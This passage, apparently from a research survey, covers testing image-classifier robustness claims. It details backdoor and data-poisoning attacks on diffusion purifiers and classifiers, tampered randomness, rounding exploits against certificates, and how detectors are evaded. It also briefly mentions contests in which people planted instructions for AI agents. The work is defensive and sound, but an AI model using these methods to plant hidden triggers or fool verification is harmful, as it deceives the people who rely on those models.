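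The lower bound is only reliable if the program that computes it is correct. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claimed proof, and requiring checkable proofs is still a long-term goal. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in a published Lipschitz certifier that an attacker could exploit by choosing a model's initial weights. Even if the model was then trained for robustness, the certifier could certify images that were not robust.

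## Checking the defender's own components

Robustness claims depend on correct verification software, but also on other components that testers usually take for granted. Defenders rarely build their whole system themselves. They download trained weights, collect images from the internet and use public software libraries, any of which may contain accidental faults or deliberate tampering.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false | How to check it |
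|---|---|---|
| The purifier's weights are honest | The purifier lets a secret pattern through but passes ordinary tests | Compare its answers with those of a purifier from an unrelated source, or train one from trusted data |
| The purifier's training data are clean | The same, even if the defender did the training | Record where the images came from; retrain without doubtful ones and compare |
| The classifier's weights are honest | Someone with a secret key can change the label of any image | No test is certain to find this; control the training, including its random numbers |
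| The random numbers follow the assumed distribution | Smoothing certificates state radii that are too large | Test large samples of the noise; repeat some certificates with another generator |
| Rounding errors do not matter | Adversarial examples exist just inside a certified radius | Use a certifier that bounds the rounding errors |
| Libraries, compilers and hardware work as documented | The running model differs from the published one, or an attack gets wrong gradients | Run the same images on an independently built system and compare the scores |

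### A backdoor in a downloaded purifier

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and later activates with a pattern called a trigger. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents DIFF2, an attack that plants backdoors in diffusion purifiers. Training a diffusion model can take weeks on several graphics processors, so many defenders download one. The attacker publishes a tampered purifier and needs no access to the defender's classifier.

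To make a trigger image, the attacker blends a fixed pattern r into an ordinary picture x:

trigger image = (1 − α) · x + α · r.

The pattern covers the whole picture, and α is 0.05 by default, so it contributes 5% of each pixel value. Li and colleagues first search for a pattern that makes substitute classifiers mislabel as many pictures as possible. They then fine-tune the purifier to minimise

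(error in estimating the noise on clean images) + λ · (error in estimating the noise on trigger images),

where λ is a weight. Training on clean images preserves the purifier's normal behaviour. Training on trigger images teaches it to treat the pattern as part of the picture, so it removes the noise and passes the pattern on to the classifier. An honest purifier largely removes the pattern.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier.

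| | Honest purifier | Backdoored purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | 86.3% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Errors on trigger images | 11.6% | 81.7% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5, clean images | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5, trigger images | 59.8% | 8.7% |

Ordinary tests would miss this backdoor. The 2.2-point drop under AutoAttack on 10,000 test images is larger than chance would explain, but a buyer has no copy of the same purifier without the backdoor to compare it with.

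The accuracies under attack are also far too high for both purifiers. Attacks with exact gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy below 50% at the same limit. In the DIFF2 results, the backdoored system kept about 90% accuracy under PGD at every limit from 4/255 to 20/255. If the pattern is itself a valid image, a 5% blend changes no value by more than 12.75/255, so every trigger image lies within the 20/255 limit. The system classifies only 18.3% of them correctly, so PGD missed adversarial examples for most of the test set. A stronger attack might still not reveal the backdoor, because it would also lower the accuracy of a purifier without one.

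By the same arithmetic, some trigger images fall outside a limit of 8/255. Only a blend of about 3% or less is sure to stay within it. Li and colleagues tried blends from 2% to 10% and found that the error rate rose and then levelled off. They found the best balance between strength and visibility at about 6%.

The attack works better when the substitute classifiers closely resemble the real one. The 81.7% matches the error rate reported for a pattern built against three substitutes. With a single ResNet-18 as the substitute, the error rate was 78.6% on a ResNet-50 but only 35.4% on a vision transformer, a network with a very different design. Adding a transformer to the substitutes raised the error rate on the vision transformer to 57.3%. On ImageNet, the error rates were 74.2% for a ResNet-50 and 45.7% for a transformer. Adding more noise before purification did not help the defender, since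 the error rate stayed near 78% as the noising stage grew from 25 to 125 steps.

An attacker can also plant the backdoor without publishing a model, by adding trigger images to the data a defender uses to fine-tune a purifier that has no backdoor. The error rate on trigger images was 41.5% when 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning images (about 150 of 50,000) carried the trigger, 74.9% when 1% did, and 79.1% when 2% did. Clean accuracy stayed at about 89%. A defender who downloads a purifier from a reputable source is therefore still at risk if they later train it on data from the open internet.

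### What a smoothing certificate still guarantees

The theorem behind randomized smoothing covers any base classifier, including one with a tampered denoiser. If the backdoored system certifies a clean picture to a radius of 0.5, every image within that distance gets the same majority label, even if it carries a trigger. A correctly computed certificate therefore holds despite the tampering, though the tampering can shrink the certified radii.

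The trigger works because it moves the picture further than the certified radius. Suppose the pattern differs from the picture by 0.5 at each of the 3,072 values. A 6% blend then changes every value by 0.03, for an ℓ2 distance of 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.7. The default 5% blend gives a distance of about 1.4. Li and colleagues tested certificates at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, with a noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 votes. The largest radius this procedure can certify at the usual error rate is 1.60, so none of its certificates could have covered the 6% blend.

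The 8.7% in the table is the share of trigger images that receive the correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

One of the certified accuracies must be wrong or come from different settings. At a radius of 1.0, Li and colleagues list 17.4% for trigger images, twice the figure at 0.5. This is impossible for a single system, because any image certified to 1.0 is also certified to 0.5. They suggest that a larger perturbation disrupts the trigger, but certifying to a larger radius doesn't perturb the image any more. Both figures are far below those for the purifier without the backdoor, 59.8% and 46.7%, so the backdoor clearly lowers certified accuracy.

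### Attempts to remove the backdoor

Li and colleagues tried several countermeasures on CIFAR-10.

| Countermeasure | Attack success on trigger images | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the purified image within 8/255 of the submitted one | 85.6% | Accuracy on adversarial images falls to 33.4% |
| Keep it within 16/255 | 87.4% | Accuracy on adversarial images is 83.9% |
| Use an adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 22.2% | Clean accuracy is 80.2% |
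| The same, against a new trigger with a 20% blend | 49.5% | Clean accuracy is 82.3% |
| Remove the purifier's most sensitive neurons | Below 20% (one chosen label) | Clean accuracy falls below 25% |

Adversarial training did better than it may seem, because the classifier already mislabelled 19.8% of clean images and the original trigger added only 2.4 points. Li and colleagues argue that a new trigger largely defeats this protection, but they made it four times as strong as the original. Their 20% blend can change a pixel value by up to 51/255, which is much easier to notice.

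They also propose a test for the backdoor. The tester adds noise to clean pictures until almost nothing of them remains, lets the purifier rebuild them, and classifies the results. A backdoored purifier tends to produce pictures containing the trigger, so their labels should cluster. The test measures this by entropy, which is 3.3 bits when ten labels are equally common and about 1.5 bits when 78% of the pictures share one label and the rest are evenly spread. Among ten clean and ten backdoored purifiers, the test clearly identified backdoors meant to produce one particular label. For backdoors meant only to cause some error, the results overlapped with those of clean purifiers.

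An attacker can avoid the test with a trigger that does not fool classifiers by itself, such as a 5×5 patch in the corner. The purifier then has to preserve the patch and add the adversarial change. This version of the attack caused errors on 87.3% of trigger images, but it lowered clean accuracy from 89.2% to 80.6%, which an ordinary test is more likely to catch.

Comparing two purifiers from unrelated sources is simpler. In the DIFF2 results, the purifier without a backdoor led to correct labels on 88.4% of trigger images and the backdoored one on 18.3%, so the resulting labels must have differed on at least 70% of them. On clean images, the labels differed on at most 21.8%. A sudden rise in differing labels would therefore warn an operator that someone is using a trigger, although a single difference is weak evidence. The comparison fails if both purifiers contain the same backdoor, for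 example because they share training data.

### Detectors for backdoored diffusion models

Most detectors target backdoors in image generation, where a diffusion model starts from pure noise and a backdoored one produces an image chosen by the attacker when that noise contains a trigger. A backdoor in a purifier is different because the defender draws the noise and the attacker controls the submitted picture.

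Elijah, a detector from 2023, tries to reconstruct the trigger from how it shifts the model's output at the first denoising step. It then adds the reconstructed trigger to fresh noise and checks whether the generated images are suspiciously alike. Li and colleagues argue that this would not detect DIFF2, which has no single target image because the model reproduces each trigger picture. This is plausible, but they report no experiment to support it.

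Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, extend the reconstruction to many denoising steps and also search for a trigger that makes two runs from different starting noise behave alike. They report near-perfect detection, including cases with complex triggers where Elijah and another detector, TERD, did poorly. Two further detectors, UFID and DisDet, need a list of candidate triggers, which a defender rarely has. But Truong and Le's method also assumes a trigger in the starting noise and a single target image, so it may not detect backdoors in purifiers as reliably. Attackers can also use it to strengthen an existing trigger and cut the training a backdoor needs by a factor of up to 20.

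The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, records acceptable results for reconstruction in more than half of the programme's test rounds. It also warns that reconstruction assumes a small, consistent trigger and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label. DIFF2 uses the same pattern on every image, which should make reconstruction easier if the tester searches for patterns in the submitted picture. The tester could use exact gradients through the purifier to look for one small change that fools the whole system on many pictures. Li and colleagues did not try this.

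Reconstruction can also take a lot of work. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger Elijah can recover, but only by searching one category at a time and generating 512 images for each candidate, which someone then has to inspect. One pass would produce 5,120 images for the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and 512,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

Attackers are finding triggers that leave fewer traces. *TooBad* (2026) optimises the trigger on a clean model before planting the backdoor, so that the model already leans towards the attacker's target. This cuts the time needed to plant the backdoor about tenfold and requires very little poisoned data. *Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the artistic style of a submitted picture as the trigger, which leaves no fixed pattern to reconstruct, and reports that most existing detectors miss it. The paper tests image generation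 rather than purification, but the attacker controls the submitted picture in both. Detectors for diffusion models that take an image as input have begun to appear. One is DADet (2025), cited in *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), which presents its own detector based on how consistent a model's noise estimates are over time.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so well that finding it would require breaking modern cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for two constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

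One backdoor works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The trainer adds a small step to the network that treats part of the image as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and changes the label if the signature is valid. If the scheme needs 512 bits, the attacker could write them into the lowest bit of 512 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changing no value by more than 1/255.

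Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find a single image on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with full access to the weights. Every attack in a robustness test would therefore give the same result on both. If the original had a robust accuracy of 61%, the altered one would also score 61%, although the key holder could reduce its accuracy to 0%. Seeing some trigger images does not help an outsider make new ones. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the step that checks for a trigger, so someone who examines the network's structure might notice it.

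Their other construction withstands such an examination, but covers only simple networks. One example has a single hidden layer of cosine units and gives the answer

sign of the sum over i of wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws each list of numbers gᵢ from a normal distribution and then trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ so that, for a secret change k, every product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the image then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the cosine's sign and so reverses the classifier's answer. Telling these gᵢ apart from an honest trainer's would require solving a lattice problem, the type of problem some modern encryption relies on. Anyone who sees the same image with and without the change can subtract one from the other to find k, so others can easily reuse the backdoor.

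This result also limits certification. A sound certifier cannot certify the backdoored network at any radius larger than k, because every image has an adversarial example within that distance. If a fast certifier certified many images on the honest network at such a radius, someone could use its certificates to tell the two networks apart, contradicting the proof. No fast certifier can therefore give useful certificates at that radius for honest networks of this type. The proof does not affect Lipschitz-bounded networks or smoothed classifiers that already have valid certificates.

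Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar proof for a single hidden layer of ReLU units. It is still an open question whether someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a deep network with every layer trained by gradient descent. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes a later theory of backdoor defence by Christiano and others, in which the trigger is drawn at random from ordinary inputs. This makes the defender's task easier in one respect, since a real attacker would choose the trigger.

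Further training is not a reliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every weight, which means gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Smoothing helps when the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change. A client can instead supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Such proofs take far more computation than the training itself. They also suit only a trainer who rents out computing power, not one hired for expertise in designing the model.

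### Tampered random numbers

A smoothing certificate also depends on random numbers, because the theorem assumes normally distributed noise. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, and recomputed the certificates of 500 CIFAR-10 images. The last column of the table shows how often the altered generator passed a test of whether ones and zeros are equally common in a million bits. A sound generator should pass at least 980 times out of 1,000.

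| Change to the noise | Images with a radius over 1.5 times the original | Largest increase | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make every value positive | 28% | 81-fold | 0 |
| Make some negative values positive | 9% | 18-fold | 299 |
| Move some values closer to zero | 7% | 6-fold | 309 |

Making the noise positive turns much of it into a general brightening of the image. The remaining random variation is about 40% weaker than it should be, so the label changes less often and the computed radius grows. The largest increases are a poor guide to a typical image, and the radius shrank for 24% of the images even when every noise value was positive.

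NIST, the US standards agency, recommends at least 100 bits for this test. With 100 bits, the test missed the two subtler changes, and the pass rate fell substantially only above 100,000 bits. A larger sample adds little work for the tester, because a million bits supply the noise for only about five CIFAR-10 images. A certificate with 10,000 votes uses about 2,000 times as many bits.

The tester should also examine the finished noise. With 5,000 noise values, a standard normality test detected the version that made some negative values positive but not the one that moved some values closer to zero. Dahiya and colleagues recommend about 100,000 values and several different tests, because each test catches different changes. A generator could also produce correct noise during testing and faulty noise afterwards, which is a reason to recompute some certificates with a generator from another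 source.

An attacker could also tamper with the compiler or the computers that run the model. This can leave the published weights unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the tampering. Comparing the model's scores on two independent systems would expose a fault that is always present, but not one that only a trigger activates.

### Rounding errors inside the certified radius

Certificates can fail even if nobody has tampered with anything, because proofs assume exact numbers and computers round them. For a classifier that takes the sign of a weighted sum, w · x + b, the exact certified radius is

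R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

If rounding makes the computed radius slightly larger than R, an image between the two distances can have a different label. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, search for such images. They find the direction in which a wrong label is closest, move the image in that direction by the computed radius, and try many values that differ only in their last digits. Ordinary PGD misses these cases because its steps are too coarse.

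The search succeeded for more than half of the images on random weighted-sum classifiers and for up to 23% of images on a weighted-sum classifier trained on MNIST digits. It also beat a prominent network verifier on up to 15% of MNIST images. In these figures, an attack is successful if its size, computed with ordinary rounding, is within the radius. When Jin and colleagues required the true size to be within the radius, the success rates fell but stayed above zero. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard had already used rounding errors to fool verifiers, but with specially prepared networks or images.

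Saving the image to an ordinary file would undo many of these attacks. Some rely on differences of about 10⁻¹³, whereas neighbouring values in a file differ by 1/255. The attacks still disprove a certificate that is supposed to hold without exception, and some rounding errors are much larger. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues show that an attack can succeed even after 0.1 is subtracted. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range that is sure to contain the exact one. The certifier then reports the lower end of the range for the radius.

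The network rounds its own calculations too. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents the first check for Lipschitz certificates that accounts for both sources of error. Rounding can make a network's outputs for two images differ by a fixed amount however close the images are, so the network as run has no Lipschitz bound. The check therefore uses the bound K for exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores of any image within the radius. For example, a network might have a margin of 2.25 and K = 4, and rounding might change the margin by at most 0.01 on any image. At a distance of 0.5, the margin is then at least 2.25 − 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.23, so the image keeps its certificate. The rounding error counts twice because it can affect both the original and the altered image.

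### Weaknesses shared by related defences

A second purifier helps to expose a backdoor in the first, but gives much less protection against ordinary adversarial examples. In their July 2026 study, Wang and colleagues built adversarial images through one simple diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others. The average success rate against the eight was 79.5%. The study's reported average of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier. A defender who picked one of the eight at random for each image, to be less predictable, would therefore still face an average success rate of 79.5%.

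To look for a common cause, Wang and colleagues mapped how each purifier responds to small random changes to a picture. The maps show where the purifier removes a change, where it shifts the picture in the same direction regardless of the change, and where its output still depends on the change. Every pair of purifiers had similar maps, but this is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because two maps also count as similar when both purifiers smooth the same areas.

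Their comparison of substitute purifiers is more convincing. Images built through a simple averaging filter rarely fooled DiffPure, and they fooled three other diffusion purifiers at most 13.2% of the time. Images built through the diffusion purifier fooled the same three 58.0% to 91.2% of the time. The diffusion purifiers must therefore share weaknesses that the filter does not have.

Attacks transfer less well between adversarially trained classifiers than between robust image encoders, the components through which a language model receives pictures. An attack built on one such classifier was 10% to 32% as successful against another as an attack built directly on the target. For the encoders, the range was 43% to 91%. Wang and colleagues recommend that designers aim for defences with different weaknesses, as well as making each one stronger.

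Anyone who combines two defences should measure how often one image fools both, because their separate scores only narrow this to a wide range. In the study, the attack succeeded on 63.6% of images with DiffPure and 58.0% with ContrastDiff, another diffusion purifier. It therefore fooled both on between 21.6% and 58.0% of the images. If the two failed independently, the figure would be about 37%.

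## Having outsiders test the defence

The designers of a defence usually test it themselves, and their mistakes tend to make it look more robust than it is. A fault in an attack program nearly always weakens the attack, which raises the measured robust accuracy. A designer who measures 5% will look for the cause, but one who measures the hoped-for 90% may not. Peer review does not reliably catch such errors. Carlini (2024) argues in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a claim of a small improvement. Outsiders have the opposite bias, because they hope their attack succeeds and may overlook a fault that makes it look too strong.

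### What an outsider needs

An outsider needs the exact weights, code that runs, enough computing time and permission to publish whatever the test shows. Getting the code to run is often the first obstacle. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers with public code for *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of published defences. After a few hours of work on each paper, they could run the defences from only 46 (22%). Most failures came from outdated libraries and missing instructions for installation or training.

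An outsider without the original weights has to train a new model, and the designers can then object that the training went wrong. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) avoided this objection by attacking 100 newly trained copies of AI-Guardian, a defence published at a leading security conference, and then the designers' own models. Accuracy fell to 0% on both at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25.

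Permission to publish matters most when a company hires the tester. If the contract lets the company hold back bad results, buyers will see only the good ones. Both sides should therefore agree in the contract, before the test begins, to publish the results.

### Sabre

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

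Some of the results in the Sabre paper could not have come from a sound test. Sabre kept about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a perturbation limit that lets an attacker turn every image grey. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it images of the paper, along with the checklist he and colleagues published in 2019.

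The evaluation code made Sabre look more robust than it was. Sabre's filter was differentiable, but the code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The designers then changed the defence three times, and each time Carlini broke it by changing one line of code.

| Code release | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
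|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unnecessary BPDA | Remove it | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step whose computed slope had the wrong sign | Put BPDA around the rounding | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels, which made the gradient zero | Leave out the rounding while building the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The second result was open to dispute because Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself, and the designers said this model needed a different adjustment. They released their own weights with the third version, which Carlini broke the same day. The attack on the fourth version is odd, and Carlini does not explain why it works. But if an image is within the limit and the defence mislabels it, it is a valid adversarial example, however the tester found it. Carlini sent the designers a set of these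 images and asked them several times to check the result, without success.

The designers accepted that the first attack worked, but defended their evaluation in a reply that Carlini printed in full. They agreed that adversarial examples must exist at ε = 0.5, but said an attack would not necessarily find them. This concedes the main point, that their accuracy figures partly measured the weakness of the attacks. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean the best of several existing attacks on each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. They also said that attacks without gradients were outside their threat model, although a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients. Their account of the code changed too. They first told Carlini that they had accidentally left out the rounding, which they called a necessary part of Sabre, but later said that the version without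 rounding matched the original experiments.

The attacks took little work, though Carlini does not report how many hours or how much computing they required. Carlini first made the critique public on 6 May 2024, and the exchange lasted about a month. Carlini updated the critique after each release to correct the record. It mentions no correction by the conference, so someone who reads only the published Sabre paper may not learn of the dispute.

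### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In the second dispute, the outsiders made a serious error. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It takes a prediction from each of many layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer can dominate. It then subtracts each label's highest score across the layers from all of that label's scores. In the released code, the label's final score is the third-highest of the resulting scores.

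The designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. As further evidence of robustness, they pointed out that when they altered a plain grey image to make the network assign it a chosen label, the result had features that people could recognise. Robust networks often have this property, but some non-robust networks have it too.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and found clear signs of gradient masking. On a deliberately vulnerable copy of the defence, the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time. They then strengthened PGD one step at a time, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

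| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The test used only 100 images, so the last row has a margin of error of six to seven points, but the fall from AutoAttack's figures is far larger. Zhang and colleagues do not report the total computation required. The final attack takes up to 400 steps and averages 100 runs at each, so it could need 40,000 gradient computations per image.

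These are the corrected results. The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero because of a fault in the attack code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied its limit of 8/255 to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports finding the error by rebuilding the attack and tracking the size of the change, which had reached about 30.5/255 after four rounds. Fort then found the faulty lines in the outsiders' private code. Designers therefore need access to the attack code as much as outsiders need access to the defence.

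Correcting the record was easier than in the Sabre case. The paper's first author confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and its senior author, Tramèr, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The revised paper opens with a correction and a note thanking Fort for finding the error. It also includes results from a second team that had tested the defence independently. An attack based on APGD reduced accuracy to 13.8% and 15.9%, within three percentage points of the PGD results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and scoring them with a separate program that runs the original defence and measures each image's distance from its original image.

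Fort still disagrees about how weak the defence is, and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a larger model. This does not contradict the 13.8%, which was measured on a different model. Outsiders could not check Fort's figure when Zhang and colleagues wrote, because the designers had not released their larger models or the code to train them. Even if Fort's figure is right, 20% is less than half the 48% first claimed.

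Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. A lecture audience agreed with the network that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. This evidence is thin because it covers only two images and the audience chose from a short list of labels. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their altered images had recognisable features of the new label and others did not. Researchers could settle how many of the attacks should count by showing people every successful adversarial image, with all 100 labels to choose from.

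### Competitions and the GARD programme

Both disputes began because particular researchers chose to test those defences. A competition gives many attackers a reason to test a defence. NIST recommends such contests because real attackers keep changing their methods, so a fixed test goes out of date.

Two large contests tested language-model agents rather than image classifiers, but their results are useful for anyone planning a contest on images. In one, run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to plant harmful instructions in material that an agent would read. They succeeded 8,648 times against 13 models, and at least 0.5% of attempts succeeded against each model. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate until the contest closed, so the final count depends partly on the closing date. Organisers should publish how the count grew over time.

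The UK's AI Security Institute describes a contest in which over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on AI agents succeeded, or about 3%. That low rate is misleading, because nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. A contest on image classifiers should therefore report the share of images on which anyone fooled the classifier, as well as the share of attempts that succeeded.

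Governments can also pay for organised testing. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the *GARD* programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to find defences against broad categories of attack, and a way to test them in realistic scenarios instead of by simple accuracy scores. Its partners, which included IBM, MITRE and Google Research, built a test bed called Armory. According to DARPA (2021), testers can alter Armory's scenarios to see whether a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks. Armory takes many of its attacks from a public library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The programme had reached its seventh evaluation by 2023, with tests that included tracking objects in a driving simulator, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*.

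GARD's public legacy is mainly its tools. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a DARPA official, Turek, as saying that the programme built "state-of-the-art defenses" and gave some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA's page on the programme lists software, data and training material but no scores, so readers can't use it to judge whether the defences were state of the art. The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. The original Armory is now only for GARD participants, and *Armory-library* replaces it for everyone else.

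### AI agents as testers

One of GARD's products, a Google collection of simplified defences for students, became part of AutoAdvExBench, a test for AI agents. The test combines 24 defences from the collection with 51 real implementations from the 46 papers whose code ran. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that the defence mislabels.

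General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini, Rando and colleagues built an agent that follows the steps a human tester would take. The last column shows for how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, completed each step.

| Step | Task | Real defences completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the defence on an image and return a probability for each label | 31 |
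| 2 | Rewrite it so that gradients can pass through | 22 |
| 3 | Try the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient is useful | 13 |
| 4 | Extend this to PGD | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences at the first step, before it had tried any attack. Old code was a particular problem, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. At later steps, gradient masking was the usual obstacle. In one case, the agent replaced a part of the defence that had no gradient with a made-up one that was useless for finding adversarial examples.

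The final results come from Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, the version published at a conference that July.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Testing only on the exercises' tidy code would not have shown most of that progress.

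In this benchmark, a defence is "broken" if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. Breaking a defence in this sense does not always refute its designers' claim. The level-set defence that Croce and Hein tested would barely count as broken, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was only three points below the figure its designers reported. Some of the defences have published attacks that the models may have seen in training. This probably did not raise the scores much, because giving an agent the attack paper barely helped it.

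No scores for 2026 models appear to be public. The newest model in Carlini's published attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores on real defences rose quickly in 2025, so current agents would probably score well above 37%.

*ARMOR++* (July 2026) tested attacks on deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or fake. AI agents combined several kinds of attack and fooled an adversarially trained detector 19.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the best attack without agents. The agents did not adapt their attack to the defence, so this was an easier test for the defence than AutoAdvExBench.

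Agents are already cheap enough for designers to use before publication. In the March 2025 version of the benchmark, the models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A successful attack would save the designers from publishing a false claim, but a failed one would be little evidence that the defence is robust, since the agent may never have got the code to run properly.

### When the weights must stay secret

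Some companies will not show their weights to outsiders. Testers must then either use black-box attacks, which are much easier to withstand, or take the company's word. For certificates, the company can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The company first publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs a certifier privately on an agreed image and produces a proof that it ran the certifier correctly with the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a company with limited computing power cannot feasibly forge a proof of a false statement.

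Das, Ng and colleagues published such a system, *Azkaban*, in September 2026. It proves that a range calculation through the network, much like the interval method described earlier, certifies the image. Cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers, so the program has to round the weights and all later results, and the rounding errors can produce a certificate for an image that is not robust. Azkaban's intervals account for the rounding, so the certificate remains valid. It handles fully connected and convolutional networks. Das and colleagues report that it is up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system for proving fairness, a related property, and works on much larger networks.

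Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, report that systems of that earlier generation handled networks of about 100 parameters. They describe a rival system, PANDA, which they say produces proofs faster than Azkaban does, and much smaller ones. PANDA proves the linear bounds of CROWN. For a handwritten-digit network with 2.9 million parameters, one proof took 226 seconds to produce on a single processor core and 9.6 seconds to check. CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds, so secrecy multiplied the company's computing time by about 500. Each proof covers one claim about one image. At that rate, 1,000 proofs would take about 63 hours to produce and 2.7 hours to check, and would fill 17 gigabytes.

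PANDA is fast, but its guarantee is weaker because it does not rule out false certificates caused by rounding. Zhong and colleagues report that it certified every claim that CROWN had certified, but they tested it on no other claims, so the experiment could not reveal a false certificate. Their test program also leaves out the part that hides the weights. They expect that including this part would slow the program by a small constant factor, and they warn against using the program to protect a real model.

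Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, keep both the image and the weights secret by having the two sides compute the bounds together, which takes 0.1 to 200 seconds. Zhong and colleagues point out that this method assumes the company follows the protocol and produces no proof that others can check. It is therefore better suited to partners who trust each other than to an outsider checking a doubtful claim.

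A company using any of these systems can still publish only the certificates that succeed, so the tester should choose the images and count every missing proof as a failure. The proof also applies only to the committed weights, and the company could give its customers a different model. To rule this out, the company would have to prove that each answer came from the committed model, or let a trusted inspector, such as a legal assessment body, compare the two models confidentially.

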